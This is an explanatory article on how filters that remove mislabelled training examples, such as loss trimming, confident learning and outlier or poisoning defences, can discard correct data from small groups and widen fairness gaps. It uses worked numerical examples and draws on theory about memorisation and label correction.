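# Why removing noisy training data can widen gaps between groups

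## What are robust training and group disparity?

Robust training is a set of methods for minimising the damage that errors in training data do to a machine-learning model. A group disparity is a difference between groups of people in how well a model works for them or how often it gives them the favourable answer. Researchers long treated these as separate problems. In the survey *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021), Whang, Roh and colleagues described the two fields as converging, because errors and bias occur in the same training data and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

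### Labels, loss and label noise

Most of this work concerns supervised learning. A developer collects examples, each pairing a case with a label, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it or a loan applicant's financial history with whether they repaid. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions match the labels more closely.

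Loss measures how badly the model's prediction fits an example's recorded label. The most common loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If a photograph's recorded label is "cat" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the model gives it 0.05, the loss is about 3. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples.

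Label noise means recorded labels that differ from the true label, and the noise rate is the share of recorded labels that are wrong, either overall or within one group. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 62 robust training methods, cites noise rates between 8.0% and 38.5% for real-world datasets. Neural networks are especially vulnerable to label noise because they have enough parameters to memorise a whole training set, including its wrong labels, and doing so makes them perform worse on new cases. The usual methods for preventing memorisation help only in part. In the survey, a network trained with these methods on an image benchmark with 40% of its labels corrupted still performed much worse than the same network trained on clean labels.

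Some wrong labels are plain mistakes. Whang and colleagues describe an animal dataset whose annotators mistook cheetahs for jaguars, and note that people labelling the mood of a text often disagree about whether it is positive or negative. Developers who want to save money get labels from crowd workers, labelling software or the words around an image on a web page, and all of these add errors.

Other labels are wrong because the records behind them are skewed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points to arrest data, which are skewed against Black Americans because of how poorer neighbourhoods are policed, and to medical data, which miss illness in people who get poor care or none. In such cases the noise rate can differ between groups. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) uses the example of criminal justice, where courts want to know who will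 reoffend but the data show only who was rearrested. The paper assumes that some people reoffend without being rearrested but that the police make no false arrests, and it lets the noise rate vary with a person's race, age and criminal history.

Attackers also change labels on purpose (label flipping) or publish doctored datasets for other people's web crawlers to collect. Defenders mostly look for outliers and discard them, much as robust training does with accidental errors. Whang and colleagues reported in 2021 that no existing defence coped adequately with carefully designed attacks.

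Robust training is different from adversarial robustness, which is a trained model's resistance to small changes in its input, such as a few altered pixels. NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attacks that make such changes as "evasion" and attacks on the training data as "poisoning". Only poisoning is relevant to the methods described below.

The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. In symmetric noise, the simplest model, a true label is equally likely to turn into any of the wrong ones. In asymmetric noise, some confusions are more likely than others, so a dog is mislabelled as a cat more often than as a fish. In instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the features of the case, as with arrest records and missed diagnoses. Song and colleagues observed that most methods assumed one of the two simpler patterns and that few researchers had looked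 closely at instance-dependent noise. Most methods were therefore not designed for the kind of noise most likely to affect groups unevenly.

### Four ways to train on noisy data

Surveys cut the field up differently, but four families cover most of it, and *Fine-Grained Classification with Noisy Labels* (2023) uses the same four.

- Removal methods pick out the examples whose labels look wrong and train on the rest.
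- Down-weighting methods keep every example but multiply the loss of suspicious ones by a small number, so that those examples have less pull on the parameters.
- Label correction replaces a suspicious label, wholly or in part, with the model's own prediction.
- Noise-resistant losses change the measure of fit. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability on the recorded label approaches zero, whereas a loss such as mean absolute error has a ceiling, so no single wrong label can dominate.

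The categories of robust training methods overlap. Removing an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) classifies selection as a special case of reweighting. Some hybrid methods discard only the suspicious label and keep the photograph or text as unlabelled data.

Removal matters most here, and its errors are the hardest to undo, because a model can still learn from a correct example with a low weight but not from a deleted one. A filter is any rule that removes the training examples it marks as wrong or low quality. A typical filter scores each example and drops those above a threshold. Loss trimming, the simplest version, drops the examples with the highest loss and trains on the rest. This works because networks tend to learn simple, general patterns early and fit wrong labels later, so for a while the mislabeled examples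 have higher loss.

No filter separates correct labels from wrong ones perfectly. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many detectors on image and tabular data and found none that was best in every setting. They note that removal can still help because the harm from wrong labels often outweighs the benefit of having more data, but this describes only the overall effect. Song and colleagues describe "over-cleaning" as a known fault of older cleaning methods, which deleted too many correct examples. Whang and colleagues similarly object that selecting examples by low loss favours easy ones and discards useful hard ones.

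Two rates describe a filter's mistakes within each group. The catch rate is the share of the group's wrong examples that the filter removes, and the false removal rate is the share of the group's correct examples that it removes. A small group is any group that supplies few of the training examples, such as a demographic group or a class of object photographed against an unusual background. In a hypothetical training set, 800 examples come from a large group and 200 from a small group, and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong. A filter drops 100 examples, 80 of them wrong and 20 correct. Over the whole set, it has removed 80% of the wrong examples and only about 2% of the correct ones, which looks very good. But if 18 of the 20 correct examples came from the small group, the false removal rate is 10% in the small group (18 of 180) and 0.3% in the large one (2 of 720), even if the catch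 rate is 80% in both.

### Measuring the gap between groups

The effect of such a filter on the finished model has to be measured separately, on people the model has not seen. Suppose a lender trains a model to predict who will repay, once on all its data and once on filtered data, then tests both versions on the same 1,000 applicants, whose true outcomes it knows. The lender approves applicants who are predicted to repay. The numbers are invented.

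| Applicants | Large group, no filter | Small group, no filter | Large group, with filter | Small group, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 320 | 60 | 360 | 36 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 80 | 20 | 40 | 44 |
| Would not repay, approved (false positives) | 80 | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| Would not repay, refused (true negatives) | 320 | 100 | 360 | 116 |

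The lender's overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, rises from 80% to 87.2%. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst (here the small group), falls from 80% to 76%.

The other common measures compare rates between the groups. The demographic-parity gap is the difference in the rate of positive predictions, here the approval rate. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference in recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds (for the lender, the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan). The equalized-odds gap compares positive-prediction rates among people with the same true label, so it covers both recall and the false-positive rate (among applicants who would not repay, the share who get a loan). It is usually reported as the larger of the two differences. The predictive-parity gap is the difference in precision,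 the share of positive predictions that are correct.

| Rate | No filter: large / small | Gap, in points | With filter: large / small | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate (demographic parity) | 50% / 40% | 10 | 50% / 20% | 30 |
| Recall (equal opportunity) | 80% / 75% | 5 | 90% / 45% | 45 |
| False-positive rate | 20% / 16.7% | 3.3 | 10% / 3.3% | 6.7 |
| Larger of the two rows above (equalized odds) | | 5 | | 45 |
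| Precision (predictive parity) | 80% / 75% | 5 | 90% / 90% | 0 |

The predictive-parity gap closes completely while every other gap widens. The filtered model approves few members of the small group. Nearly all of them repay, but the model rejects more than half of the members who would have repaid. A lender that looked only at precision would conclude that filtering had made the model fairer.

Closing the gap in approval rates can open a gap in precision. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity under those names, objects to demographic parity because a decision-maker can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. For example, the lender could approve 60 more members of the small group at random, which would make the approval rates match at 50%. But only 16 or 17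 of the 60 would be likely to repay, so precision in the small group would drop from 90% to about 53%, and the predictive-parity gap would grow from zero to more than 37 points.

Arithmetic ties these measures together. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the relation, which holds within any one group:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{recall}$$

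Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group whose true label is positive. It is 0.5 in the lender's large group and 0.4 in the small one. If the lender repairs the filtered model so that recall in the small group rises from 45% to 90%, matching the large group, and precision stays at 90% in both, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 6.7% for the small group and 10% for the large one. Equal opportunity and predictive parity now both hold, which *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows is possible even when base rates differ. Equalized odds still fails because the false-positive rates differ by 3.3 points. The lender can't fix this without giving up equal precision, unless the model makes no false positives.

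Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were rated high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Both were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among the Black defendants and 39% among the white ones, and when base rates differ this much, an imperfect score cannot have both predictive parity and equal error rates. These recorded rates are themselves uncertain, because they come from the kind of records that *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* calls into question. Wrong labels in the test data distort any of these gaps, which is why the better experiments on filtering test their models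 on clean labels.

Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, ran one such experiment on the COMPAS data, with gender as the group. They flipped some of the training labels, fitted a simple model with and without loss trimming, and tested both on clean data. Trimming raised accuracy, especially at higher noise rates, but it also widened the equalized-odds and demographic-parity gaps. They measured these gaps by comparing each group's rate with the overall rate, which tends to give smaller figures than comparing the groups directly (37.5 points rather than 45 for the lender's recall). The noise was artificial and they gave the filter the noise rate, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary data. The result raises the question of how a step that improves average accuracy can widen the gap between groups, or even lower accuracy for one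 of them.

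## Why does a filter for wrong labels discard more of a small group?

A loss-based filter removes the examples on which the current model does badly. Some of these have wrong labels, but others have correct labels and follow a pattern the model has not learned. Loss alone cannot distinguish the two, so the filter removes both. Because a model is least likely to learn patterns that appear in only a few examples, a small group loses a larger share of its correct data.

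### Loss trimming step by step

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, set out the version of loss trimming that later work usually takes as its reference point. It descends from least trimmed squares, a method that the statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1984 for fitting models to data with outliers. A developer has *n* training examples and chooses a fraction *α* to keep, based on an estimate of how many labels are correct. The goal is to find the parameters *θ* and the subset *S* that together give the lowest total loss:

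$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor}\ \sum_{i\in S}\ell_\theta(s_i)$$

Here $\ell_\theta(s_i)$ is the loss of example *i* under the parameters *θ*, and the condition under the second "min" fixes the size of the subset at *αn*, rounded down. Nobody can solve this by trying every subset, since there are about 17 trillion ways to drop 10 examples out of just 100. The procedure therefore alternates between two easy problems:

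1. Fit a model to all *n* examples.
2. Compute each example's loss under that model and rank the examples.
3. Keep the *αn* examples with the lowest loss.
4. Fit a new model to those examples only.
5. Go back to step 2 and rank all *n* examples again, including the dropped ones. Stop after a fixed number of rounds.

A dropped example can return if a later model fits it. In their image experiments, Shen and Sanghavi restarted the network from random parameters in each round and cut the early rounds short, so that it had less time to memorise wrong labels. They changed 30% of the labels at random in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training then reached 73.6% accuracy, trimming reached 88.2%, and training on only the correctly labelled examples reached 90.7%.

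Low loss is still among the most widely used signs of a correct label, according to *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026). Many newer methods look for low-loss examples within each small batch of training data. One of them, Co-teaching, trains two networks at once, and each picks the low-loss examples that the other will learn from.

Shen and Sanghavi mostly set *α* five percentage points below the true share of correct labels, to check that the method could tolerate a wrong estimate. Larger errors in *α* lowered accuracy. On a small set of handwritten digits with 10% random label errors, keeping 75% of the examples gave 90.3% accuracy, compared with 92.5% without trimming.

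### Two causes of a high loss

Training lowers the average loss, so the model fits the pattern that most of the data follows. Suppose 100 photographs look nearly the same to the model, and 90 have the label "cat" while 10 have the label "dog" by mistake. The average loss is lowest when the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. The loss is then about 0.1 for each of the 90 and 2.3 for each of the 10, so ranking the photographs from highest to lowest loss puts the mislabelled ones first.

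Now suppose the labels are all correct, and the 10 are dogs of a rare breed that the model has not learned to distinguish from cats. The best probability for "cat" is again 0.9, and the losses are again 0.1 and 2.3, because the loss depends only on the model's output and the recorded label, which are the same in both cases. More generally, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) acknowledge in *Confident Learning* that label noise cannot be distinguished from the model's own errors without some condition on the model's predictions.

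When there are only two possible labels, simple arithmetic connects the two kinds of error. The recorded label and the prediction disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If both are wrong, they agree. So a filter that drops every disagreement will drop a correct example wherever the model errs, and will miss a wrong label wherever the model errs. If the label errors within a group are random, then for that group:

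$$\text{false removal rate} = \text{the model's error rate}$$

$$\text{catch rate} = 1 - \text{the model's error rate}$$

When the model does badly on a group, the filter removes more of that group's correct examples and leaves more of its wrong ones.

A filter can discard more of a small group just because the model is less confident about it, even if the model's predictions are right. A correct label to which the model gives a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, and one at 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, so a filter that must remove a set number of examples removes the second one first. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a toy dataset of 100 points, 90 in one class and 10 in the other, with five labels flipped from each class. A common detector gave its lowest scores, which mark suspected errors, to the small class,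 including its correct labels, because the model was underconfident about that class and overconfident about the large one.

Something similar happens with real data. Roh and colleagues split the COMPAS records into four sets by gender and recorded outcome. The smallest set had the highest loss throughout training, so trimming at any stage would have discarded the largest share of that set. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025), low-loss selection discarded every correctly labeled example of two rare classes of skin lesion early in training, which left the model with zero accuracy on both.

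High loss is an imperfect sign of a wrong label, even before groups are compared. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) trained a small classifier on the output of DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, and added artificial label noise. The losses of correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%, with the most overlap when 40% of the labels were wrong in an asymmetric pattern. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) removed the highest-loss examples in 11 noisy settings. Of these, 75.3% had wrong labels and the rest were correct. Neither result is broken down by group. Which groups lose more correct examples depends on where the model errs.

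### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A training set has 10,000 examples with two possible labels. Group A supplies 9,000 of them and group B supplies 1,000. The example rests on six assumptions:

- Exactly 10% of the recorded labels are wrong in every part of the data, and the errors are random.
- One simple rule gives the true label for everyone in A and for 700 members of B. For the other 300 members of B, the true label is the opposite of what the rule predicts. These 300 have features that set them apart from everyone else, so they form a distinct region of the data.
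- The model that does the filtering learns A's rule and nothing more.
- The filter drops every example whose recorded label disagrees with that model.
- The final classifier copies the recorded label of the nearest training example, and this neighbour always comes from the same part of the data.
- The test uses true labels and the same mix of people as the training set.

The third assumption is plausible because learning B's exception improves the model's fit only slightly. The recorded labels agree with A's rule in 8,100 examples from A, in 630 of the 700 ordinary examples from B, and in the 30 examples from B's distinct region whose wrong labels happen to match the rule. That is 8,760 out of 10,000, or 87.6%. A model that also learned B's exception would match 9,000 labels, or 90%, a gain of only 2.4 percentage points. A model that can draw only a straight boundary may be unable to make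 that improvement, and a neural network that stops training early may not have reached it yet. The size of the group matters because the gain grows with it. If B had 5,000 of the 10,000 examples and the same 30% of them were exceptions, the gain would be 12 points, and training would be much less likely to miss it.

The filter now removes every disagreement.

- In A, 10% of 9,000 labels are wrong, and all 900 of them disagree with the rule. The filter removes these 900 and no correct examples.
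- In the ordinary part of B, 10% of 700 labels are wrong. The filter removes these 70 and no correct examples.
- In B's distinct region, the 270 correct labels disagree with the rule, so the filter removes all of them. The 30 wrong labels agree with it and stay.

| Part of the data | Correct, before | Wrong, before | Correct, removed | Wrong, removed | Correct, kept | Wrong, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
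| Group A | 8,100 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 8,100 | 0 |
| Group B, ordinary | 630 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 630 | 0 |
| Group B, distinct region | 270 | 30 | 270 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| All | 9,000 | 1,000 | 270 | 970 | 8,730 | 30 |

The filter works very well on the dataset as a whole. It catches 97% of the wrong labels (970 of 1,000), removes 3% of the correct ones (270 of 9,000), and cuts the noise rate from 10% to 0.3% (30 of 8,760). But A loses 10% of its examples while B loses 34%, and 270 of the 340 examples B loses were correctly labeled. The catch rate is 100% in A and 70% in B (70 of 100), and the false removal rate is zero in A and 30% in B (270 of 900). These rates match the formulas above, because A's rule is wrong for 30% of B.

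The final classifier gives each example the label of its nearest neighbour. Before filtering, that label is correct 90% of the time in every region, so accuracy is 90% in both groups. After filtering, every remaining label is correct in A and in the ordinary part of B, but every remaining label in the distinct region is wrong. Accuracy in B therefore falls to (700 × 100% + 300 × 0%) ÷ 1,000 = 70%, while overall accuracy rises to (9,000 × 100% + 1,000 × 70%) ÷ 10,000 = 97%.

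| Accuracy on true labels | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 90% | 97% |
| Group A | 90% | 100% |
| Group B | 90% | 70% |
| Group B, distinct region | 90% | 0% |

The final classifier could have learned B's exception from the 270 correct examples in the unfiltered data. By deleting them, the filter passed the simpler model's mistake on to the final classifier. Removing the 30 wrong labels as well would probably not have helped, because the nearest remaining examples would then come from outside the region, where labels follow A's rule. If the developer had also used the simple model for the final predictions, accuracy in B would have been 70% with or without the filter. In this example, the filter does harm only because the final model can learn something that the filtering model cannot.

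Dropping every disagreement differs slightly from loss trimming, which drops a fixed number of examples. With two labels and cross-entropy loss, a disagreement means that the recorded label has a probability below 0.5, so its loss is above 0.69, while an agreement has a loss below 0.69. The 1,240 disagreements therefore have the 1,240 highest losses. If a developer follows Shen and Sanghavi and keeps 85% of the examples, trimming drops 1,500, made up of all 1,240 disagreements and 260 agreements.

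A developer who kept exactly 90% of the examples would do less damage, because trimming would drop only 1,000 of the 1,240 disagreements. If the 240 survivors were a random selection, about 52 correct examples would remain in the distinct region alongside the 30 wrong ones. Accuracy would be about 98% in A and 88% in B. The gap would still open, but B would end up 2 points below its starting point instead of 20. The large drop in the main example depends on the filter removing nearly all of the evidence.

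### What repetition adds

Repeating the procedure tends to entrench an early mistake, although it could in principle repair one, because each round ranks the dropped examples again. Suppose the simple model in the worked example gives A's rule the same probability for every case. In the first round, the best probability is 0.876, the share of recorded labels that agree with the rule, and each of B's 270 correct but exceptional examples has a loss of about 2.1. The filter then drops the labels that disagree with the rule. The rule matches all 8,760 remaining labels, so the next model gives it a probability closer to 1. At 0.99, each of those 270 examples has a loss of 4.6, so they are further from being restored than when the filter first removed them.

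A developer would also find this failure hard to notice. The refitted model agrees with every label it was trained on. If the developer cleans the validation data (the examples set aside for checking the model) with the same filter, accuracy there will be 100% as well, because the filter has removed every case that could show the rule failing.

Theoretical results for simpler models are consistent with this. In *Iterative Least Trimmed Squares for Mixed Linear Regression*, Shen and Sanghavi (2019) studied data in which examples follow different linear rules and it is unknown which rule each follows. They proved that, under certain conditions, repeated trimming and refitting converges to the rule closest to the starting model. The fraction of data kept must be smaller than the share that follows that rule, and the starting model must be close enough to it. A related theorem in the 2018 paper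 bounds the error that remains after each round by the ratio of the model's distance from the nearest rule to its distance from the next nearest. This ratio falls as the model approaches one rule, so the approach speeds up.

Shen and Sanghavi wanted this behaviour because they aimed to recover the rules one at a time. It is a concern for anyone who wants a single model that serves everybody, because trimming treats examples that follow a second, equally genuine rule like corrupted ones. Trimming usually starts from a fit to all the data, which tends to be closest to the rule that most examples follow. In that case, the final model follows the large group's rule.

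These proofs cover linear models with well-behaved features. They do not show that a neural network will do the same. Unlike these models, a network can learn a rare pattern alongside a common one with enough training. Shen and Sanghavi listed as an open question why wrong labels have higher loss early in a network's training, and when they would not.

### Other filters and their scores

Many filters use a score other than the loss. This changes which correct examples are at risk of being discarded, and some of these filters would do much better on the worked example, but each one treats some kind of unusualness in an example as a sign that its label is wrong.

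Confident learning, a method from Northcutt and colleagues, uses cross-validation. It trains on part of the data and predicts the rest, so that no example is scored by a model that has memorised its label. Each label's threshold is the average probability the model gives that label among the examples that carry it. An example becomes suspect when its probability for some other label reaches that label's threshold. These thresholds compensate for a model's lower confidence about a rare class, which plain loss does not do. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* found that 84.6% of the examples removed by confident learning had wrong labels, compared with 75.3% when the examples with the highest loss were removed.

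Confident learning sets a threshold for each label, not for each group. In the worked example, if the two labels are equally common throughout and the model always gives A's rule a probability of 0.876, both thresholds are about 0.78. The model's probability exceeds the threshold in all 1,240 disagreements, so confident learning removes the same examples as the simple filter, including the 270 correctly labeled ones. Northcutt and colleagues used the simple filter as one of the baselines for their method.

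Margin ranking averages each example's margin over the course of training. The margin is the model's score for the recorded label minus its highest score for any other label, and a low or negative average suggests a wrong label. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) explains that a developer sets the cutoff by deliberately moving some examples into a made-up extra class and using their margins for comparison. Averaging helps with a pattern that the model learns late, since the later margins will be positive, but not with a pattern that it never learns.

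**Neighbourhood filters** check whether an example sits among others with the same label. One such filter, TopoFilter, assumes that correct examples form dense clusters in the model's internal representation of the data and that wrong ones lie at the edges of clusters or alone. A filter that compared each example with its nearest neighbours would do well on the worked example, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones by nine to one in B's distinct region. It would find the 30 real errors and keep most of the correct examples. It would fail if the region's 300 people were so few or so scattered that their nearest neighbours mostly came from outside it.

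Outlier detectors flag unusual cases without using the labels. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024) tested several types. Local outlier factor compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. Isolation forest counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each case and then reconstructs it. It scores each case by its reconstruction error, and it learns to compress the most common patterns best.

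A small group can stand out on any of these scores just because it is small. As *FairOD* (2020) puts it, detectors exist to find statistical minorities, and social minorities are often statistical minorities too. Ding and colleagues simulated two groups with equal rates of true outliers, then introduced biases one at a time, such as deleting up to 80% of one group. All four detectors they tested, including one designed with fairness in mind, were susceptible to bias, though to different kinds. Outlier detection also ignores the label, so it removes correct and wrong labels alike from any region it marks as unusual.

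Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, designed a filter called EPIC to defend against attackers who plant doctored examples. They argued that dropping the highest-loss examples removes many clean ones and misses the planted examples that make an attack work. An example's gradient is the direction and size of the change it would make to the model's parameters, and the gradients of these planted examples differ from those of the rest of their class and from one another. Repeatedly during training, EPIC picks a set of central examples within each class, assigns every other example to the central one with the most similar gradient, and drops any central example with no others assigned to it.

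EPIC finds isolated examples well, and Yang and colleagues report only a slight loss of overall accuracy. But a correct example from a very small group can also have a gradient that few others share. In *Like Oil and Water* (2024), Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues ran EPIC on photographs of birds in which the smallest group was water birds shown against land. EPIC removed images from that group at about the same rate as the planted examples.

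## Can any rule tell a rare example from a mislabelled one?

EPIC's trouble with the bird photographs might be a flaw in that one filter, which a better score could fix, or the training data might lack the information that any filter would need. For examples with few or no others like them, theoretical results mostly support the second explanation, although each result depends heavily on its assumptions.

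### Examples that appear only once

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, which are sets of similar cases, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a dataset of *n* examples contains many of them exactly once. Feldman calls these lone examples singletons and divides them into two kinds. An "atypical" singleton comes from a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/*n*, so more of its members will probably appear after training. An "outlier" comes from a subpopulation so rare that another member will almost certainly never appear. One example is not enough to tell which kind it is, even though learning its label improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation if it is atypical and gains nothing if it is an outlier.

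One of Feldman's examples shows how much a learner's error can rise if it ignores subpopulations that appear only once in the training data. Half of the population belongs to atypical subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1/*n*, and half belongs to outlier subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1/*n*². There are two possible labels, and knowing one subpopulation's label does not help predict another's. With 10,000 training examples, about 1,840 atypical subpopulations and 5,000 outlier subpopulations appear exactly once. Only the atypical singletons, 27% of the total, are worth learning, but a learner that does not know the frequencies cannot tell which they are. If it learns all the singletons, its error rate is about 34%, the lowest possible in this setting. If it ignores them all and guesses, its error rate is about 43%.

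The general theorem holds for every learning algorithm, including one that filters its data before training. Its simplest form, in expected values, is:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \text{number of singletons the model gets wrong}$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^{2}(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here *α* is the frequency of a subpopulation, and *τ*₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once. The full theorem adds similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on. In the example above, *τ*₁ is about 0.27/*n*. Feldman also analyses a more realistic case, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples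 are singletons. In a task with ten classes, the lowest possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that ignores the singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

These figures assume correct labels. For noisy labels, Feldman multiplies the error added by ignoring singletons by a confidence margin, which is the probability that a singleton's recorded label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative, given the rest of the data. With two labels, a 20% noise rate and no other information about the labels, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the first example, this lowers the added error from 9.2 points to about 5.5. Learning all the singletons' labels is still the best policy, even though one in five is wrong, because the rest of the data can't be used to identify the wrong ones.

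A model's prediction may help show whether a label is correct, even for an unfamiliar case. If there are two possible labels and the model's errors are independent of the labelling errors, a label that disagrees with the prediction is more likely right than wrong whenever the model's error rate on unfamiliar cases exceeds the noise rate. That is why most of the labels deleted from group B in the worked example were correct. A developer can estimate the model's error rate for a well-sampled subpopulation, but not for one that appears only once.

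Feldman also calculates how limiting memorisation can increase error more for one group than another. Both groups contain 5,000 subpopulations, but one supplies 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. The learner's memorisation is limited so that seeing an example's label can raise its chance of predicting that label by at most half. This limit adds about 1.5 points of error in the large group and 3.5 in the small one. Regularisation, model compression and privacy protections all impose limits of this kind. Deleting an example is stricter, since the model then cannot memorise it at all.

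How widely this argument applies depends on the frequencies of the rare subpopulations. If no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/*n*, ignoring singletons barely reduces accuracy. The basic proof also treats each subpopulation as a single point. To cover images or text, Feldman assumes that what a model learns about one member of a subpopulation carries over to the others. This is provable for some linear classifiers and plausible for neural networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, accepts the argument but cautions that it is unclear how well the theory transfers to typical datasets, and that memorising errors can be harmful when the noise rate is high.

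In follow-up experiments on standard image datasets, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that the memorised examples were a mix of outliers, wrong labels and correct but unusual cases, and that removing them lowered accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples also helps on test cases that combine their features in new ways. The problem for filters, according to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, is that mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare subpopulations are statistically indistinguishable at training time.

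### Cases that appear a few times

A case with several near-copies is easier to judge, because their labels can be compared. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) uses Feldman's framework to study how much this comparison helps. A case appears *l* times in the training data, and each copy gets its own label, with independent errors. Liu assumes that a large network memorises its training data. For example, if two of three very similar cat photographs are labelled "cat", the network predicts "cat" two-thirds of the time.

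Liu then asks whether a standard remedy improves on plain memorisation. Loss correction uses the noise rate, which the developer must know, to adjust the loss so that errors cancel out on average. With two labels and the same noise rate *e* in both directions, it amounts to training on a corrected share of "cat" labels:

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{s-e}{1-2e}$$

where *s* is the recorded share, and any result below 0 or above 1 becomes 0 or 1. At a 20% noise rate, a recorded share of two-thirds becomes 78%, and a share of one-third becomes 22%. Correction therefore strengthens whichever label is in the majority. It helps when most of the labels are right and backfires when most are wrong.

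Liu's Theorem 7 covers the good outcome. If at least one of the labels is wrong, correction lowers the error on that case with a probability of at least

$$1-e^{-2l\left(\frac12-r\right)^2}$$

where *r* is the noise rate for that case and the other *e* is the usual constant, about 2.718. The probability approaches 1 as *l* grows. Theorem 8 covers the bad outcome and gives a lower bound on the chance that correction raises the error. For small odd numbers of copies, however, the bound in Theorem 8 is higher than the true probability. At three copies and 20% noise it gives 21%, although the true chance that most of the labels are wrong is 10.4%. The proof uses an approximation for exactly half of the labels being wrong, which is impossible with three. The exact figures come from the binomial distribution:

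| Copies of the case | All labels right: no change | Most right, some wrong: correction helps | Most wrong, some right: correction backfires | All labels wrong: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 38.4% | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 61.4% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| 21 | 0.9% | 99.0% | 0.1% | about 0% |

The chance that most labels are wrong is the sum of the last two columns, about 10% for three copies, 6% for five and 0.1% for 21. Correction has no effect on a case with a single copy, because there is no second label to compare. A group whose cases mostly appear 21 times gets almost all of the benefit. A group whose cases appear three times gets much less benefit and nearly all of the harm. Liu also notes that rare cases may have a higher noise rate because people find them harder to recognise. At 40% noise, most labels are wrong for 35% of the cases with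 three copies.

Liu shows that memorising wrong labels does the most damage on frequent cases, which are also the easiest to repair. A developer who applies correction will therefore usually see a large improvement in overall accuracy and may miss the rare cases that got worse. Peer loss, which does not require the noise rate, has the same weakness and pushes the model even harder towards the majority label. Label smoothing, which mixes each recorded label with a uniform guess, moves predictions in the opposite direction. It does better than correction when most labels are wrong and worse when most are right, so Liu suggests it as the safer choice for rare cases.

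The theorems are about correcting labels, but the same arithmetic applies to a filter that keeps the copies with each case's majority label and deletes the rest. If a case has three copies and 20% of labels are wrong, the filter leaves it with only wrong labels 10.4% of the time. The analysis also treats each case in isolation, whereas a real network can draw on other, less similar cases, which may make its predictions better or worse than the table implies.

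### Tampered examples and the highest loss

Neither result covers an attacker, who can choose which labels to change. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues proved a result for this case, in a setting with two classes and two kinds of background, which make four groups. The attacker copies examples from the group that the model fits best, flips their labels and adds them to the training data.

Suppose the model gives the true label an average probability of 0.95 in the best-fitted group. After the flip, the recorded label has an average probability of 0.05. If the true label averages 0.30 in the smallest legitimate group, the tampered examples fit worse than that group does. The authors prove that the tampered examples fit worse than every legitimate group, but they first assume that the true label's probability in the best-fitted group is higher than the flipped label's probability in any group.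 In this example, that is equivalent to assuming that every legitimate group stays above 0.05, so the assumption already contains nearly all of the result. They justify it by noting that a realistic attacker can add only a few examples.

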